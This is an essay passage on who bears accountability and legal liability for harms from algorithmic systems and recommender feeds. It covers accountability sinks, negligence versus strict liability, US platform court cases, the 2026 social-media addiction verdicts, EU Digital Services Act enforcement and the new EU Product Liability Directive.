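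Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, describes how organisations can avoid accountability without anyone intending it. His book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) defines an "accountability sink" as an arrangement in which a rule or process determines the decision, so the person who announces it can't change it and complaints never reach anyone who could. In 1999, for example, staff of the airline KLM destroyed 440 squirrels in an industrial shredder at Amsterdam's airport because the animals lacked the right papers. The airline apologised, but its staff had followed an official order, and the people who wrote the rules had presumably never imagined such a shipment.

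Davies's principle is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. He builds on Stafford Beer's cybernetics, and adds to the philosophers' accounts that a lack of accountability can cause a loss of control as well as result from one. Complaints are feedback, and if they never reach a person with the power to act, the organisation loses a chance to correct itself. Some accountability sinks are still useful. For example, denying tax inspectors the power to waive bills prevents them from waiving their friends' bills.

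The obvious remedy is to put a person back into the process. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) argues that this person can spot and correct the system's mistakes, and can also serve as an "accountable entity" who bears the consequences and so has a reason to prevent mistakes. Holding the person accountable is fair only if they are able to spot and correct those mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

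The distinction can be hard to apply. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, who police said had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have watched the road, so she was not merely a scapegoat, but Uber had designed a test that relied on one person staying alert while the car did nearly all the driving.

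### Responsibility without fault

Luciano Floridi (2016) proposed dropping the two conditions for distributed moral actions, in which many individually harmless acts combine to cause something good or bad. If thousands of people each watch a cruel video for a few seconds, for instance, a recommender may show it to millions. Floridi's "faultless responsibility" assigns full responsibility to everyone in the network whose actions helped cause the outcome, whatever they intended or knew, though this default can be overridden. People who know the rule in advance have a reason to change what they do.

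Floridi compares this with backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, which sends the error in the network's output back through its connections and adjusts them. But backpropagation corrects some connections more than others. If one connection carries a signal of 3 into a simple output unit and another carries 1, the first gets three times the correction. A scheme that divided responsibility this way would give nearly all the responsibility for a recommender to the company and almost none to each viewer.

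Floridi's default requires only that a person contributed to the outcome, so it relies on none of the four tests. The main objection is that this is unfair to a viewer who could have changed nothing. Floridi can answer that the aim is to improve what the network does, and that nobody has to feel guilty or go to prison. That answer is reasonable when a network's members can coordinate, but it is less convincing for YouTube, where a billion fully responsible viewers would still have no practical way to change the result.

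Strict liability, an old legal rule, also dispenses with fault but picks out one party, often the maker of a dangerous product. It must pay for the harm even if it was careful. Under the more usual rule of negligence, it pays only if it was careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for carelessness:

B < P × L

A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm the precaution would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L).

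Suppose a feature earns a company $5 million a year and causes users an expected $9 million of harm. A $2 million safeguard would reduce the expected harm to $4 million. It prevents $5 million of harm for $2 million, so skipping it would be negligent. The table gives the company's profit, in millions of dollars, under each rule.

| What the company does | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
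| Offers the feature without the safeguard | 5 − 9 = −4 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| Offers it with the safeguard | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 2 − 4 = −1 |
| Withdraws it | 0 | 0 |

Under negligence the company adds the safeguard but keeps the feature, leaving users with $4 million of harm, whereas strict liability leads it to withdraw the feature because it does more harm than it earns. Steven Shavell argued more generally in 1980 that negligence encourages people to be careful, while strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity they undertake.

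The rule therefore relies mainly on the test of stopping. A company doesn't need to steer a feature precisely, or foresee whom it will hurt, if it can estimate the average harm and withdraw the feature when the damages are too high. But profit may understate a feature's value. If users in the example also got $3 million of enjoyment from the feature for free, it would be worth keeping, but the company would still withdraw it. Lawmakers can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by limiting strict liability to serious harms such as physical injury.

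Blame and compensation come after a harm. In 2021 Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues called instead for "stewardship" of global collective behaviour. They argued that within a few decades digital networks had changed how billions of people communicate, and that there was no reason to expect reliable information to win out by itself. They wanted the study of collective behaviour to become a crisis discipline, like conservation biology, whose researchers have to advise before they fully understand the system.

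Kang Hao Cheong and Michael Jones replied that this was too slow and called for an immediate "scale reduction". In *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021) doubted that people had ever voluntarily reduced the scale of human social life so much, and warned that sudden shocks to complex systems often cause cascading failures. They also didn't expect scientists speaking out together to be enough, since scientists had been loud and united about COVID-19 and had still failed to move many politicians.

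Stewardship requires foresight and steering in advance, but its weakness is that it leaves open who should steer. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom write that a crisis discipline must act without delay to steer a complex system, but that academics should not engage in large-scale social engineering. They leave the solution to a wider community that includes policymakers and technologists. A defender could point out that conservation biologists don't own forests either, yet their warnings led governments to give public agencies a duty to protect forests. But those warnings had practical force only once someone had that duty.

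### Standing back and choosing

American courts have mostly asked what a company itself did or chose. On New Year's Day 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul, and the Islamic State claimed responsibility. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that allows claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They argued that the companies' recommendation software had helped the group reach supporters.

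In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the software was "agnostic" about content because it matched any kind of post with users likely to look at it. Once it was running, he wrote, the companies had at most "stood back and watched". This reasoning depends on both steering and foresight, since the companies had not directed their systems towards the attack and had no specific knowledge of it.

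The objection is that doing nothing is also a choice, especially for a company that makes money in the meantime. Thomas answered that aiding a crime requires conscious and culpable participation in it. Otherwise, a telephone company would be liable for every plot its customers discussed. This is a good reason not to treat Twitter as an accomplice to murder, but it doesn't settle whether a company can be negligent in how it designs a recommender, which was not the claim before the court.

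A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), platforms benefited from the opposite description. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, reasoned that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to a feed, much as a newspaper editor does, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. The court sent both cases back to lower courts for a fuller analysis. It did not decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the company's own.

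In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked whether any human makes an expressive choice if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool", ask it to remove hateful content, and let it decide what is hateful. She did not answer, but she suggested that constitutional protection might weaken as people move further from the decision. Under the tests, the owners have set the goal but may no longer be steering.

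One could object that a newspaper's owner keeps this protection even when an editor makes the decisions. The comparison is imperfect because an editor has her own views to express, while a model might apply an idea of hatefulness that nobody at the company holds. How much the owners test and correct the model would then matter a great deal.

A platform company would prefer to be treated as a passive host when someone sues it and as an editor when a state tries to regulate it. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) made it harder to take both positions. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on her For You feed. Her mother sued, and TikTok relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which since 1996 has protected websites from liability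 for information that someone else provides.

The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, as *Moody* suggests, then a recommendation isn't simply someone else's information. It therefore allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed, without deciding whether TikTok was liable. The court added that the case might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. The ruling relies on steering, because TikTok's software recommended the video to the child.

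Critics of *Anderson* object that Congress passed Section 230 so that websites could select and remove posts without becoming liable for the rest. They argue that little of this protection remains if every selection counts as the site's own speech. Another appeals court took the more traditional view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) and dismissed claims that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise a mass murderer. Supporters of *Anderson* can reply that websites would keep their immunity for merely hosting a video, and that a victim would still have to prove the rest of her case. But *Anderson*'s reasoning could encourage companies to exercise less judgement, because a feed without standards might look less like their own speech.

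### The trials over addictive design

Lawyers for young users avoided much of this argument by suing over features that a company builds itself, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a user never reaches the end. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, who said that using Instagram and YouTube from a young age had led to addiction, depression and suicidal thoughts.

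According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta ($4.2 million) and 30 per cent to YouTube ($1.8 million). The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous. They also found that the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately.

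The verdict relies on a company's ability to steer its platform and foresee the effects, and the plaintiff's lawyers chose claims for which both were fairly easy to argue. Nobody can fully predict which videos a recommender will show a girl over ten years, but a company can turn autoplay on or off for everyone.

Meta's main objection is that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". But the jury didn't have to find a single cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. A second objection is that design and content can't be separated so neatly, since an endless series of dull videos wouldn't hook anyone. That is true, but interesting videos might do less harm if users had to decide to watch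 each one.

The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal shortly afterwards. Google argues that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. Higher courts could still decide that Section 230 covers these features, so the verdict is not yet a dependable precedent.

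Cases brought by state governments have led to larger sums. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating state laws on child exploitation, and Meta said it would appeal. In August the company settled with nearly every American state and territory and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the settlement at $17.1 billion, while the Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) gives a total of up to $18 billion.

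That October Meta also settled with two teenagers whose case was to be the second Los Angeles trial. The teenagers had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, so Snap was the only defendant left. Settlements can change a platform faster than an appeal, but they leave open whether the company was at fault. Thousands of similar lawsuits are still pending.

### A European duty to look for trouble

The European Union relies less on lawsuits after a harm and more on prevention. Article 34 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public health and the well-being of minors. The assessment must cover how the recommender affects each risk. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate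 and effective measures to reduce the risks.

On Matthias's account, a company that can't predict what its system will do has an excuse, but under the DSA it can be in breach for not having tried hard enough to find out. Article 35 adds a duty to steer, though the company only has to reduce risks, not control each outcome.

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission applied these rules to a feedback loop. Its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. One such video may be harmless and within TikTok's rules. The Commission is concerned about "rabbit holes", in which a series of videos on the same theme affects a vulnerable person.

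TikTok does try to vary its recommendations and offers a "not interested" button. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission found the button may not be enough, because the software gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want. Suppose each minute of viewing adds 3 points to a topic's score and pressing the button subtracts 2. A girl who watches a dieting video for a minute and then presses the button still raises the topic's score by 1. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, give more weight to users' stated preferences and test the algorithm regularly.

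In its own 2025 risk report, which Isola (2026) examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing can harm people even when every video is allowed. It calls this problem "Concentrated Content" but rates it only as part of a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and excessive use. TikTok puts the category's risk at medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

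The lower rating rests partly on how many videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that this is the wrong evidence, because the measure against repetition applies to videos that don't break the rules. A platform could remove every forbidden video and still show someone five permitted ones in a row about feeling worthless. The report also doesn't say how much repetition TikTok allows.

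TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how the platform works (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can respond before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has also made preliminary findings about addictive design against TikTok (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026) and Meta (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, July 2026).

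Fines have been much rarer. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report, counts 20 preliminary findings but only three fines.

| Date | Company | Fine | Main breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | €120 million | Transparency failures, including a deceptive verification system |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | €200 million | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million | Inadequate assessment and reduction of the same risk |

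The Commission's findings on the two shopping sites show what it expects of an assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, according to the Commission's press release, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May adds that Temu had not adequately considered how its recommender could help illegal products spread. AliExpress had overestimated its detection software and used a single measure of success that didn't show whether banned products came back. In its own tests, the Commission found that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them (PPC Land, 2026).

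Announcing the AliExpress fine, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said, "Scale is not an excuse" (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). This contradicts the view that a platform with enough users is beyond its owner's control. AliExpress plans to appeal, according to the German broadcaster DW. Temu called its fine disproportionate and said it concerned the company's first assessment, in 2024, not its current systems (Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*).

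The most serious objection to the DSA is that "systemic risk" is vague, so a company can write a reassuring report about itself, and a regulator who dislikes certain lawful opinions could press for their removal in the name of reducing risk. But the law requires independent audits, the Commission can demand internal data and test a site for itself, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. These checks are easiest to apply to goods, because an inspector can establish that a toy is unsafe. It is much harder to say how many sad videos are too many. None of the three fines concerned the effect of a social media feed on its users, so the Commission has yet to show that it can prove a case like the one against TikTok.

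Critics also complain that the Commission is slow. According to inSüdthüringen, the Commission replies that its decisions have to hold up in court and that it wants better services more than fines. It recently closed another case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised, among other things, to make it easier to report illegal content.

The law still doesn't settle whose values a platform should follow. In Rahwan's example, a speed limit of zero would prevent every road accident, but people also want to travel, so a society has to decide how much risk it accepts. An expert in the loop can keep a plane on course because everyone on board wants to land safely, but no expert can discover the right balance between a teenager's well-being and her freedom to watch what she likes. The DSA largely leaves the company to make the first attempt at striking that balance.

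### Liability for whoever can send an update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive entitles victims to compensation and defines control unusually precisely. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A manufacturer is liable for injury caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

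Under the old rules, a manufacturer could generally escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. That worked for products such as toasters, which don't change after they are sold. The new directive removes this defence for defects that come from software, updates or missing safety updates, as long as these were within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies or modifies a component, or authorises someone else to do so. It also has control if it can supply updates, even if it doesn't.

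Suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower that recognises children and stops. Two years later, the company sends an update that makes the mower worse at recognising children in hats, and the mower injures a child wearing one. The company is liable, even though the mower was safe when it left the factory. If the company had sent no update but had learned of a way to confuse the software, it could be liable for failing to fix the flaw.

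This definition requires only a limited form of steering. A manufacturer with an update channel has to be able to change its product, but not to put it into every state it wants. The directive also rejects the idea that learning creates a gap in liability. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide what safety people were entitled to expect, and the preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

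Whether a manufacturer could have foreseen a defect matters only as a narrow defence. In most countries, the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that no one, not just its own engineers, could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was within its control.

The rule gives manufacturers some incentive to cut their products off from updates, and those who keep the ability to update may object that it punishes them. The incentive is weaker than it looks, because a maker without an update channel remains liable for any defect that was there at the start. A company that sold software with the flaw in The DAO, for example, could not escape liability by giving up its power to fix it. The directive does exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it will not cover some blockchain code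 and some downloadable AI models.

It is less clear how far the directive covers social media. It applies to software that people use over the internet and counts medically recognised harm to mental health as an injury, so a European teenager might bring a claim like Kaley's. But the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so a court would have to decide whether she was injured by the videos or by the software that selected them. Nobody could claim under the directive for a feed that made a whole country's politics more hostile, because the directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data. That kind of harm comes under the DSA, whose fines don't go to the people affected.
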